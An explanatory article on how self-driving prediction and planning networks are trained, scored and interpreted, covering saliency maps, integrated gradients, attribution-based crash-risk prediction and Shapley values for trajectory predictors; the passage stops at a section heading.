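# Interpretability and training-data sensitivity of neural prediction models in autonomous driving

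## How a driving network predicts, and two questions to ask of it

Neural prediction models in a self-driving car estimate where other road users will be over the next several seconds. Engineers call each road user, whether car, cyclist or pedestrian, an agent, and they call the self-driving car the ego vehicle. A trajectory predictor outputs an agent's likely future positions, and a planner outputs the path the ego vehicle should follow. In most current research systems, both are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, that a training procedure sets from recorded driving. Nobody can read a driving rule off these parameters, which is a problem for the engineers and regulators who have to decide whether the car is safe. Researchers therefore try to work out which parts of a scene determine an output, and how much the parameters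 depend on the particular recordings in the training set.

### From sensors to a path

The traditional design is a series of separate subsystems. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists them as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns camera images, radar and lidar (laser ranging) into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction estimates how those objects will move. Planning uses those predictions to pick a path for the ego vehicle, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake. Each subsystem has its own objective, so an engineer can test it alone and see roughly where a failure began. Problems arise where the subsystems connect. A detector can score well on objects that don't affect the plan, and the object list leaves out anything the camera recorded that the list has no field for.

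In an end-to-end planner, the whole chain is trained as one system, with the final path as the objective. Some early systems went directly from pixels to steering, but many current ones keep recognisable stages. UniAD, an influential design from 2023, has modules for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting and occupancy (which patches of road other agents will fill). According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), a learned planner then draws on the internal features of all these modules. The system is end-to-end because training can use errors in the final path to adjust the parameters of the earlier modules too. Guan and colleagues point out that this makes it harder to tell which module is responsible for a good or bad result.

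Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet its safety bar. Waymo has a commercial interest in that view, as Axios notes. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its own model, which is trained end to end but also outputs explicit objects and road elements. A separate onboard layer checks each proposed path.

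### A left turn across traffic

An ego vehicle is waiting at a green light to turn left across oncoming traffic, with no green arrow. An oncoming car is in a lane reserved for turning right. If the car turns, it will enter the street the ego vehicle is turning into, but if it goes straight, it will cross the ego vehicle's path in the middle of the junction.

*Wayformer* (Nayakanti, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2022) describes the inputs a Waymo trajectory predictor would use in a case like this. One block of numbers holds the oncoming car's position, velocity, acceleration and size at each recent moment, and another holds the same quantities for the agents closest to it. The model also receives the road map, as short line segments labelled by type, and the positions and states of the nearest traffic lights. In the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public dataset used to test the model, the history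 lasts one second and the prediction covers the next eight. A planner usually also receives the ego status (the ego vehicle's measured speed, acceleration and turning rate) and a route command such as "left".

The network outputs several possible paths because the other driver's intention is hidden. Each path has a weight, and the weights sum to one. At every future time step, each path also has a mean position and a spread around it. The benchmark tests keep the six most likely paths. For the oncoming car, these might be turning right (0.80), going straight on (0.12), stopping at the line (0.05) and three minor variants that share the remaining 0.03. The planner has to choose one action based on these predictions. At an unprotected turn, it can wait, creep forward or go. A weight of 0.12 on the car crossing the junction at speed makes waiting sensible, but a weight of 0.001 might not.

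Wayformer predicts one agent at a time. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) argues that unprotected turns call for joint prediction, since each driver's actions depend on the other's. A later Waymo model, described in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), generates the movements of eight agents together, step by step, much as a language model generates words. One of the eight can be the ego vehicle, in which case the model predicts and plans in the same computation.

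A similar scene occurred on June 3, 2022. A driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was turning left when an oncoming car approached in the right-turn lane at about 40 mph, in a 25 mph zone. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the other car would turn right into the Cruise car's path, and braked hard. The other car went straight and struck the Cruise car's rear right side.

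### Training as a search for the smallest average error

Let the training set $D$ hold $n$ examples. In each, $x_i$ is a scene and $y_i$ is what the agent did next. The network $f$ with parameters $\theta$ makes a prediction for $x_i$, and a loss $\ell$ measures how far that prediction was from $y_i$. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss:

$$\hat\theta(D)=\arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

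In practice, the search starts from random values and adjusts them a little at a time, on small batches of examples, in the direction that lowers the loss. It stops at a good solution, which may not be the best one. Wayformer's loss has two parts, both based on the predicted path closest to what really happened. The first is low if that path had a high weight, and the second is low if the true positions were probable under it. Training sets can be very large. Baniodeh and colleagues used 541 million examples from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

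The effect of training data is easiest to see in a model with a single parameter $p$, the probability that a car in a right-turn lane turns right. Suppose the training set holds 100 such cars, of which 98 turned and two went straight on. The loss is $-\log p$ for a car that turned and $-\log(1-p)$ for one that did not, and the average is smallest at $p = 98/100$. Without the two exceptions, the minimum moves to $p = 1$, and the model gives zero probability to a car going straight on. With ten more exceptions, $p$ falls to 98/110, about 0.89. A real network depends on its data in the same way, but it has no such simple formula because it shares its parameters among all kinds of scenes.

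An average also favours common cases. Ettinger and colleagues observe that most recorded vehicles drive straight at constant speed. To build the Waymo dataset, they wrote database queries for situations such as merges, lane changes and unprotected turns, and selected just over 100,000 20-second scenes from a much larger collection. Different queries would select different scenes, and a network trained on those scenes would have different parameters.

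### Scoring a prediction and scoring a drive

The usual score for a trajectory predictor is minADE, the minimum average displacement error. For one agent, with $K$ predicted paths $\hat y^k$ over $T$ time steps, it is

$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert y_t-\hat y_t^{k}\rVert$$

which is the average distance, in metres, between the true path and the closest predicted one. The weights do not enter the formula. If the oncoming car goes straight on and one of the six paths did too, minADE is small even if that path had a weight of 0.001, though a planner would have treated it as next to impossible.

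A planner outputs one path, and the planning counterpart to minADE is L2 error, the straight-line distance between the planned positions and the positions the human driver reached. The human's path was only one acceptable choice. If the human waited for a gap and the planner crept forward two metres, the planner's L2 error increases even though both drove safely.

Both scores belong to open-loop evaluation, which compares outputs with recorded human driving without using them to move the car. In closed-loop evaluation, the outputs steer the car, in a simulator or on the road, so each new input depends on the previous output and small errors can build up. Usage varies for simulations in which the other traffic replays recordings and does not react to the car. *DriveE2E* (2025) calls its benchmark closed-loop because the ego vehicle moves freely through such traffic, while Waymo's *10 AI Lessons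 from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls simulation with such traffic open-loop.

The two kinds of evaluation can rank networks in opposite orders. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) reprints results from networks that learned to drive in a near-photorealistic video game. Two networks had the same architecture, but one also received the car's own past positions. On recordings kept back from training, that network had the better perplexity (a measure of surprise, where lower is better), at 0.834 against 0.989 for the other. When the networks drove, it covered 145 units of distance against the other's 269, needed 2.94 interventions against 1.30, and had 6.49 collisions against 3.38. It did worse on all three driving measures, though the collision counts varied widely from run to run.

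Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared 83 planners and found almost no correlation between displacement error and closed-loop score. But Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that closed-loop driving improved steadily as training loss fell. These findings are compatible because the Waymo team was enlarging a single design, which may well improve on every measure as it grows. Displacement error is still a poor guide to which of two different planners drives better.

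Cao and colleagues also introduced NAVSIM v2, a benchmark that tries to get some of the benefit of closed-loop testing at lower cost. Its score is the EPDMS, short for extended predictive driver model score. The planner outputs a four-second path, a simulated car follows it without further input, and the benchmark computes

$$\text{EPDMS}=NC\cdot DAC\cdot DDC\cdot TLC\cdot\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}$$

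The four factors in front are checks for at-fault collisions, staying on the drivable area, driving direction and traffic lights. The fraction averages progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two measures of comfort. Every term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. A planner that hesitates at the left turn, scoring 0.4 for progress and 1 on every other term, gets 13/16, or 81. One that turns into the oncoming car scores 0 on the collision check and therefore 0 overall. If the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene, the benchmark waives the penalty. This avoids penalising sensible manoeuvres around an obstacle, but it can also excuse bad human driving.

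On navhard, the difficult test set, the benchmark adds a second stage. It puts the planner into artificial scenes near where its first path could have ended, about twelve for each original scene, and scores it again. It averages these scores, giving more weight to scenes close to where the path did end, and multiplies the first-stage score by that average. Cao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop scores in simulation, a modest gain over 0.83 for a single stage. They do not claim a correlation with driving on real roads. In March 2026, leaderboard scores ranged from 11.4, for a car that just holds its velocity, to 56.6, for a rule-based planner with access to the true positions of everything around it. Papers such as *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) also give one-stage scores on another test set, navtest, which are not comparable with navhard scores.

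### What produced this output, and what produced this network

The output $f_{\hat\theta(D)}(x)$ depends on the scene $x$ and, through the parameters $\hat\theta$, on the training set $D$. Researchers can therefore ask what in the scene produced the output, and what in the training data produced a network that responds this way. Feature attribution addresses the first question by holding the parameters fixed and giving each part of the input a share of the responsibility. Training-data attribution addresses the second by holding the scene fixed and varying the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two rely on much the same techniques and give complementary answers. The most literal way to attribute an output to training data is to remove one example, retrain the network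 and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example in the Waymo set would take 541 million training runs, so researchers use approximations such as the influence function, which estimates the change without retraining.

Suppose that at the junction the predictor gave a right turn a probability of 0.98 and the oncoming car went straight on. Feature attribution might assign most of the responsibility to the car's position in the right-turn lane and little to its speed. This seems reasonable, since human drivers also rely on the lane. Training-data attribution could identify the recordings behind the predictor's confidence, which include many cars in such lanes that turned and a few that did not. It scores only existing examples, so it cannot directly identify missing ones, but it can show how strongly the prediction depends on the few exceptions. In the one-parameter model, removing two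 of the 98 turning cars moves $p$ from 0.98 to 0.9796, while removing the two exceptions moves it to 1, a shift about fifty times as large. An engineer can learn from feature attribution alone that the lane mattered, but she has to look at the data to learn that the remedy is more recordings of cars going straight on from the right-turn lane.

The training set also does not determine which cues the network will rely on. If nearly every turning car in the recordings was in the right-turn lane and signalling, one network can learn to rely on the lane and another on the signal, with almost the same average loss.

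### What the network uses and what matters on the road

A network uses a feature if changing that feature changes the output, but the feature may not be a cause of good driving. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. A correct feature attribution would show that the network uses the light, even though the light is an effect of braking and not a reason to brake.

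The human driver in the waiting car waits because of the oncoming traffic. The ego vehicle's speed is zero throughout the wait, and in recordings a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a tenth of a second later. A planner can therefore score well in open loop by outputting "stay" whenever its own speed is zero, but in closed loop it may never set off. A shortcut is an input pattern that produces good scores but is not a sound basis for driving, and *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* lists reliance on ego status among the shortcuts that learned planners pick up.

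Correlated inputs are another problem, because some attribution methods credit a feature that the network ignores if it is correlated with one that the network uses. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right method depends on the purpose. Someone auditing a planner needs a method that is true to the model, meaning one that credits only the features the network uses.

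Experiments can directly test whether a network uses a piece of information. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed vehicles at random from simulated scenes, which ought to make driving easier, and found that the driving got worse. The networks' outputs evidently depended on some of those vehicles in a way that good driving would not. When the team overwrote wrong predictions about a neighbouring vehicle inside the networks, the plan decoded from their internal activity moved towards a safer path. So a better prediction can produce a better plan, at least as far as the decoded plan reflects what the car would do.

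### Validation and certification

Validation means gathering evidence that a system is fit for its intended use, through simulation, track tests and driving on public roads. Certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for it, that a product meets stated requirements. In the European Union, new car models go through type approval, and a separate United Nations regulation covers software updates (Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand, 2024, *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*). The evidence and the decision both concern a particular version of the product. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which it flags poor driving, turns it into new training data, tests the improved software in simulation and releases it only after determining, under its safety framework, that it poses no unreasonable risk. Each round of retraining produces new parameters, so the earlier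 test results are, strictly speaking, about a different network.

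## Which pixels drive a steering network, from PilotNet to six-camera planners

PilotNet, a research system from NVIDIA, is a good first case for feature attribution because it has one input and one output. It takes a single image from a front-facing camera and returns a steering command, $1/r$, where $r$ is the turning radius. The value is zero on a straight road and grows as the turn tightens. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) describes a network of nine layers. The first normalises the image. The next five are convolutional, meaning that each slides small filters over its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place, in grids called feature maps. The last three are fully connected, meaning that every value feeds into every value of the next layer, and they turn the final feature maps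 into the steering command.

NVIDIA trained PilotNet on video frames paired with a human driver's steering. It added altered frames that mimic a car off-centre or at an angle, paired with the steering that would bring the car back to the middle of the lane. No label marked the lane lines, the road edge or the other cars. PilotNet could keep its lane on roads with and without markings, but that left open what it was steering by. (The later version in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) outputs a trajectory instead of a steering command.)

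### VisualBackProp and the shift test

To find out, the team used a method called VisualBackProp, which produces a mask the size of the image with a brightness between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016), in *VisualBackProp*, start from the idea that deep layers have discarded most of what is irrelevant to steering but have low resolution, while shallow layers have fine detail and a lot of clutter. The method combines them:

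1. In each convolutional layer, average all the feature maps into one.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the deepest layer to the size of the map one layer below.
3. Multiply the two maps place by place, so that a place stays bright only if both layers were active there.
4. Enlarge the product, multiply it by the next averaged map down, and repeat until the mask has the size of the input image.

Computing a mask took 2.0 milliseconds, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation, an established alternative, so the test car could display masks while driving. The masks looked sensible, highlighting lane lines and the lower edges of cars but not the nearly horizontal line of a crosswalk. On a road without markings, the mask highlighted the parked cars that showed where the road ended. In an example from another steering network, the highlighted area moved from the left lane line to the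 right one when the left line disappeared between two consecutive frames.

A sensible mask is still weak evidence, because of what the method leaves out. The value it assigns to a pixel $X$ is

$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

where $\gamma(X)$ is the pixel's own value, $c$ is a constant, each $P$ is a path from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, and the $a_e$ are the activity levels along the path. The weights of the connections do not appear. Bojarski and colleagues argue that with small filters this makes little practical difference. The sum also stops at the last convolutional layer, so it ignores the fully connected layers, an objection raised in *Towards Autonomous Driving of Personal Mobility with Small and Noisy Dataset* (2021). If someone replaced PilotNet's three fully connected layers with random numbers, the car would steer at random and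 the mask would be exactly the same. VisualBackProp shows where the convolutional layers are active, and it takes a separate experiment to find out whether that activity affects the steering.

In 2017 Bojarski and colleagues did that experiment on 200 images. They divided each image into background and salient regions, where the mask was above a threshold. They widened the salient regions by 30 pixels, because units in deep layers respond to a broad patch of the image. Then they shifted just the salient regions, just the background, or the whole image sideways, and recorded the median change in $1/r$. Shifting the salient regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect.

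This is good evidence that the salient regions contained most of what PilotNet used to steer in a typical frame. However, the team chose the 30-pixel margin by trial, and a wide margin makes the salient regions more likely to include whatever affects steering. A median over 200 images also gives little information about unusual frames, such as one in which the network steers by a shadow.

### Attention maps

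Another approach is to build the selection into the network. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, used convolutional layers like PilotNet's to turn each image into a grid of 10 by 20 cells, with 64 numbers per cell. A recurrent network, which carries a memory $h$ from frame to frame, then gives each cell $i$ a weight:

$$\alpha_{t,i}=\frac{\exp f(x_{t,i},h_{t-1})}{\sum_{j}\exp f(x_{t,j},h_{t-1})}$$

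Here $x_{t,i}$ holds the cell's numbers at time $t$, and $f$ is a small trained layer. The weights sum to one, and the network multiplies each cell's numbers by its weight before computing the steering. A cell with a weight near zero contributes almost nothing, so the weights can serve as a heat map. The weighting reduced accuracy little or not at all. On Comma.ai's published highway and city driving data, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees, depending on a training setting, compared with 2.54 degrees for a PilotNet-style network without attention.

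A high weight lets a cell's information through, but later layers may not use it. Kim and Canny report that the network attended to trees and bushes in parts of the image where road signs often appear. To find out which attended regions mattered, they grouped the bright parts of the map into blobs, blacked out one blob at a time in the input image, and ran the network again. Blacking out a blob had no real effect on the steering for 62% of the blobs in the Comma.ai recordings and 58% in a set of highway recordings from Hyundai.

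The test can also discard too much. If either lane line is enough to steer by, blacking out only one of them changes nothing, so both count as spurious. The heat map also leaves out the network's memory, through which earlier images can affect the current steering command. Attention was less informative in *Attentional Bottleneck* (2020), which added the standard mechanism to ChauffeurNet, a driving network from Waymo, and got vague maps that covered too much of the scene.

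### Gradients and the choice of baseline

If $F(x)$ is the network's steering command for image $x$, the gradient for pixel $i$ is $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the command changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient takes every layer into account, and standard software computes it for all pixels in a single backward pass.

The gradient's weakness is that it only describes the effect of small changes. Suppose a planner is already braking as hard as it can for a pedestrian. Making the pedestrian slightly more visible changes nothing, so the gradient at those pixels is zero, even though the pedestrian is the reason for braking. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a minimal example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so its gradient at an input of 2 is zero.

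Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the real image:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the minimal case, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the integral is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is how much the output changed. In general, the attributions of all pixels sum to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness. Usually 20 to 300 points along the line are enough to approximate the integral, and an engineer can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output.

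Completeness also means that integrated gradients explain how the output differs from the output at the baseline. For object recognition, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, on which the network's score for any object is close to zero, so the attributions add up to roughly the whole score. A steering network has no such neutral output, because it returns a command even for a black image, and the attributions add up to the difference from that command. With a black baseline, the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$ also gives every black pixel zero attribution, however the network uses it. A dark car at night can therefore be nearly absent from the map even if the planner stopped for it.

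The axioms behind the method also allow more than one answer. Suppose the planned speed is the lower of two limits, 1 from the car ahead and 3 from the road, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the car ahead. The Shapley value, an average over all subsets of the inputs, gives each limit half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. The straight path from baseline to input is also a choice, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes that other paths satisfy the same axioms, except possibly symmetry, which requires that interchangeable inputs get equal credit.

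Integrated gradients are still used on new driving models. *TuringPAI* (2026) compares two image encoders by attributing the planned path to pixels in seven camera views during left turns by day and by night. A pedestrian or cyclist at the front left was more apparent in one encoder's map than in the other's. The engineers suggest only that this may indicate an additional cue, and a visual comparison of maps can't support a stronger conclusion.

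### Maps that barely depend on the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps, the general name for heat maps of this kind, depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random values layer by layer, starting at the output, and recomputed the map at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which removed the real relationship between images and labels, and compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

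Plain gradients changed a great deal in both tests, as a useful method's output should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map with random parameters as with trained ones. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that involves no network. People tend to find such maps convincing because they trace the edges of objects. Integrated gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after much of the network had been randomized, but the pattern of positive and negative values was lost almost immediately.

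Later work cast doubt on the tests as a way to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise does very well on them, because noise never resembles the map made before randomisation. They also argue that the maps should stay somewhat similar, because if the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can use it, random or not. When they covered up parts of images to see which map best predicted the effect on the output, guided backpropagation did better than integrated gradients. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version of the tests. A poor score on the randomisation tests is therefore only a reason for suspicion. The case against VisualBackProp is stronger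 because, by its formula, the layers that compute the steering cannot affect the mask.

Maps also depend on settings that the user picks. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, varied the settings of several methods on 1,735 images. With LIME, which hides random sets of regions and fits a simple model to the results, changing the random seed could change the map. Another method slides a grey or black square over the image and records how the output changes. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because they never hid enough of the ball to change the output. For a ball 19 pixels wide, large squares produced a highlighted area bigger than the ball. A driving image can contain both a nearby truck and a distant child, so no single square size suits it. Averages over a dataset hid much of this instability, which matters to an investigator explaining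 a single crash.

### Sufficiency and necessity across six cameras

Attribution is harder for current planners because they take images from all around the car and output a path several seconds long. In *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed an attribution method for three of these planners, UniAD and two later end-to-end planners, BridgeAD and GenAD. They used the planners' published parameters unchanged and tested on nuScenes, a public dataset recorded by cars with six cameras.

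The method first cuts all six images into small regions of similar colour, and pools them in one set $V$. Let $\hat y$ be the path the planner outputs for the full images, and $\hat y(S)$ the path when it sees only the regions in $S$, with a fixed baseline value everywhere else. Two scores describe how well $S$ accounts for the path:

$$F_{\text{suf}}(S)=-\lVert\hat y(S)-\hat y\rVert_2,\qquad F_{\text{nec}}(S)=\lVert\hat y(V\setminus S)-\hat y\rVert_2$$

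The sufficiency score is close to zero, its maximum, if the regions in $S$ alone reproduce the path. The necessity score is high if removing them changes the path a lot. Yang and colleagues use a weighted sum of the two because either can be misleading on its own. A planner might keep its path when given only some redundant background, and it might change its path after a removal because the alteration itself disrupts its prediction. The sum also partly solves the problem of the two lane lines, since each line can get credit for being sufficient even though neither is necessary.

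Testing every subset of regions is infeasible, so the method selects regions greedily. At each step it adds the region that raises the combined score most and uses that gain as the region's attribution. Because each trial requires running the whole planner, the method saves runs by first merging neighbouring regions into groups and ranking the groups. It then ranks the regions inside each group, treating all higher-ranked groups as already selected.

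Yang and colleagues checked the maps with two common scores. Deletion removes regions in order of attribution and tracks how fast the output departs from the original, so a low score is good. Insertion adds the regions to an empty image, and a high score is good. On GenAD, the coarse-to-fine search had a deletion score of 0.109, against 0.082 for a full greedy search and 0.252 for RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image. The comparison somewhat favours the greedy methods because they choose regions by almost the same operations that the scores use. The coarse-to-fine search was the fastest of the three, but it still took about three minutes for a single moment of driving on GenAD and 21 minutes on UniAD. It can therefore help with later audits but is too slow to give warnings while the car is moving.

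### Attribution as a warning of risk

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the shape of a map can show that a plan is likely to be bad. They convert each map into shares $p$ that sum to one over all pixels of all cameras, and compute three statistics. The first is entropy, $H=-\sum p\log p$, which is low if a few pixels hold most of the attribution. The second is the spatial variance within each camera image, which is low if the attribution sits close together. The third is the Gini coefficient across the $C=6$ cameras,

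$$\text{Gini}=\frac{\sum_c\sum_{c'}|m_c-m_{c'}|}{2C\sum_c m_c}$$

where $m_c$ is camera $c$'s total attribution. It is 0 if all cameras have equal totals and 5/6 if one camera has everything. The hypothesis is that a planner relying on a small area or a single camera is fragile.

They fitted simple regression models that combine the three statistics to predict the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's, and whether the planned path overlapped a recorded obstacle at any point. The measure for collisions is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen plan with a collision gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen plan without one. Guessing gives 0.5.

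| Planner | Rank correlation with path error | Collision AUROC | Collision AUROC, unseen scenes | Collision AUROC, object layout only | Collision AUROC, RISE maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.310 | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.611 | 0.642 |
| UniAD | 0.299 | 0.770 | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.651 |
| GenAD | 0.307 | 0.765 | 0.779 | 0.635 | 0.728 |

The signal seems to be real. It also appears in scenes that were not used for fitting, and it is weaker but still present when maps from RISE replace those from the greedy search. The number and layout of visible objects predict collisions much less well, so the signal is not just a measure of how crowded the scene is.

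A rank correlation of 0.3 is still modest and leaves most of the variation in path error unexplained. Among 100 unseen plans, flagging the ten with the highest risk scores would catch about four of the ten with the largest errors and raise about six false alarms. Both outcomes are also open-loop measures, so the results may not carry over to closed-loop driving.

On UniAD, the ego vehicle's speed alone had a correlation of 0.399 with path error, higher than that of the three attribution statistics combined. Adding the statistics to speed and nine other facts about the scene raised the correlation from 0.405 to 0.478. The attribution maps cover only the camera images, but a planner can also take speed from its ego status. Because the attribution shares always sum to one, the statistics would look much the same for a planner that hardly used its cameras.

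The hypothesis about fragility has less support than the prediction, since a good planner ought to concentrate on the oncoming car when turning left across traffic. The tables also flip signs where necessary so that higher always means riskier, so they don't show whether concentrated or diffuse maps went with bad plans. The most informative statistic was entropy for BridgeAD and UniAD but spatial variance for GenAD, so an auditor would have to fit the risk score separately for each planner. The experiment used only one set of parameters per planner, so it can't show whether the fit would still hold after retraining. Yang and colleagues warn against treating an AUROC of 0.77 as a safety certificate and recommend independent closed-loop tests.

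### Locating a decision and explaining it

Suppose a map of the left turn ranks the oncoming car first and passes both tests. The planner still waits when shown only the car's pixels, and it goes when those pixels are removed. The engineer now knows which part of the image the decision depends on, though Sundararajan and colleagues caution that in any such test the output may change only because an image with missing pixels is unlike anything in the training data.

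She doesn't know what information the planner took from those pixels. It might wait because the car is moving fast, because the car's turn signal is off, or because it waits for anything car-shaped in that spot. Planners that followed each of these rules would produce the same map and pass the same tests, but they would respond differently to a parked car, or to a fast one that is signalling. A map that passes deletion tests therefore shows which pixels a decision depends on, but not why the planner made it. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their own method does not address how inputs interact or what logic the network applies.

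If a planner's braking depends on the dashboard light, as in de Haan and colleagues' example, we can reject the planner without knowing the exact rule it follows. Reliance on a plausible part of the image, such as an oncoming car, is much weaker evidence in a planner's favour, because many bad rules also use those pixels.

PilotNet's shift test, though older and simpler, went further than deletion. It moved the salient regions horizontally without changing their content, and the steering changed in proportion. This revealed part of the rule PilotNet follows, that it steers by where those features are. To learn as much about the left turn, an engineer would have to change the oncoming car's speed, lane or signal one at a time and leave the rest of the scene alone. With camera images, this requires a realistic altered video for every change. It is much easier with a trajectory predictor, which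 receives position and speed as separate numbers.

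## Shapley values applied to trajectory predictors

A trajectory predictor receives each road user, or agent, as a separate block of numbers, so an engineer can delete one agent, rerun the predictor and see what changes. *You Mostly Walk Alone* (Makansi, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) used such deletions to measure how much predictors gain from the neighbours of the target, the agent whose path is being predicted. On the usual benchmarks, deleting every neighbour made almost no difference, although developers had attributed recent predictors' good results partly to modelling interactions between agents.

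### The formula and an example

Deleting neighbours one at a time can mislead for the same reason as blacking out one of two lane lines. If two cars carry the same information, removing either one alone changes nothing. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, deals with this by testing each input in combination with every subset of the others. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ inputs and $\nu(S)$ the result when the predictor receives only the inputs in $S$. The share of input $i$ is

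$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\big(\nu(S\cup\{i\})-\nu(S)\big)$$

The difference on the right is what $i$ adds to the subset $S$. The fraction in front gives each subset size the same total weight. The result equals the average of what $i$ adds when the inputs are added one by one, taken over every possible order.

Suppose a predictor has three inputs for the oncoming car at the junction: the car's past path $P$, a car $A$ just ahead of it, and a car $B$ parked across the street. Let $\nu$ be the reduction in prediction error, in metres, compared with having none of the three. $P$ alone saves 6, $A$ alone saves 1 and $B$ alone saves 0. $P$ and $A$ together save 9, $P$ and $B$ save 6, $A$ and $B$ save 1, and all three save 9. Then

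$$\phi_P=\tfrac13(6)+\tfrac16(9-1)+\tfrac16(6-0)+\tfrac13(9-1)=7$$

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(1)+\tfrac16(9-6)+\tfrac16(1-0)+\tfrac13(9-6)=2$$

and $\phi_B=0$. $P$ and $A$ save 2 metres more together than they do separately, perhaps because the gap to the car ahead is only informative if the predictor also knows how fast the target is closing it. The Shapley value splits those 2 metres equally. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists the axioms behind the method. Besides completeness (here the shares sum to 9) and symmetry, they require that an input that never adds anything gets zero, as $B$ does, and that if $\nu$ is a weighted sum of two measures, the shares are the same weighted sum.

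### Dropping an agent

Anyone who uses the formula must choose what $\nu$ measures and what the predictor receives in place of a missing input. Makansi and colleagues attribute the prediction error rather than the predicted path. For networks that output probabilities, they use the negative log-likelihood, which is low if the true path was probable under the prediction. For PECNet, which outputs only sample paths, they use minADE. A neighbour therefore scores well only if it improves the prediction, however much it changes the predicted path.

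The predictors in the study treat a scene as a graph in which agents are nodes and an edge joins agents that may affect each other. A typical design computes features $E^{ij}$ for the edge between target $i$ and neighbour $j$, and averages them over the set $\mathcal T$ of the target's neighbours:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{j\in\mathcal T}E^{ij}$$

Makansi and colleagues remove a neighbour by cutting its edge. This takes the neighbour out of the average, so the network predicts as if that agent were absent. A street with one car fewer is still an ordinary street, so the altered input is much more natural than a photograph with a black patch.

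The target's own past path needs a different treatment, so the study replaces it with the path of a stationary agent. This baseline is not fully neutral, because a stationary history implies that the agent is probably parked. That is badly wrong for a fast car, so the real history appears very valuable by comparison. If the car really is parked, its history matches the baseline and gets no credit. The past path's share of the credit therefore depends heavily on the baseline.

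Neighbours also differ from scene to scene, so there is no fixed "neighbour 3" to average over a dataset. Makansi and colleagues take the largest neighbour contribution in each scene and average that over scenes, which gives the social interaction score:

$$\phi_{\mathcal T}=\mathbb E\Big[\max_{j\in\mathcal T}\phi(x_j)\Big]$$

They chose the maximum because usually only a few neighbours affect the target, and an average would obscure their influence. However, the score does not show which neighbours make the prediction worse.

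### Road scenes and basketball

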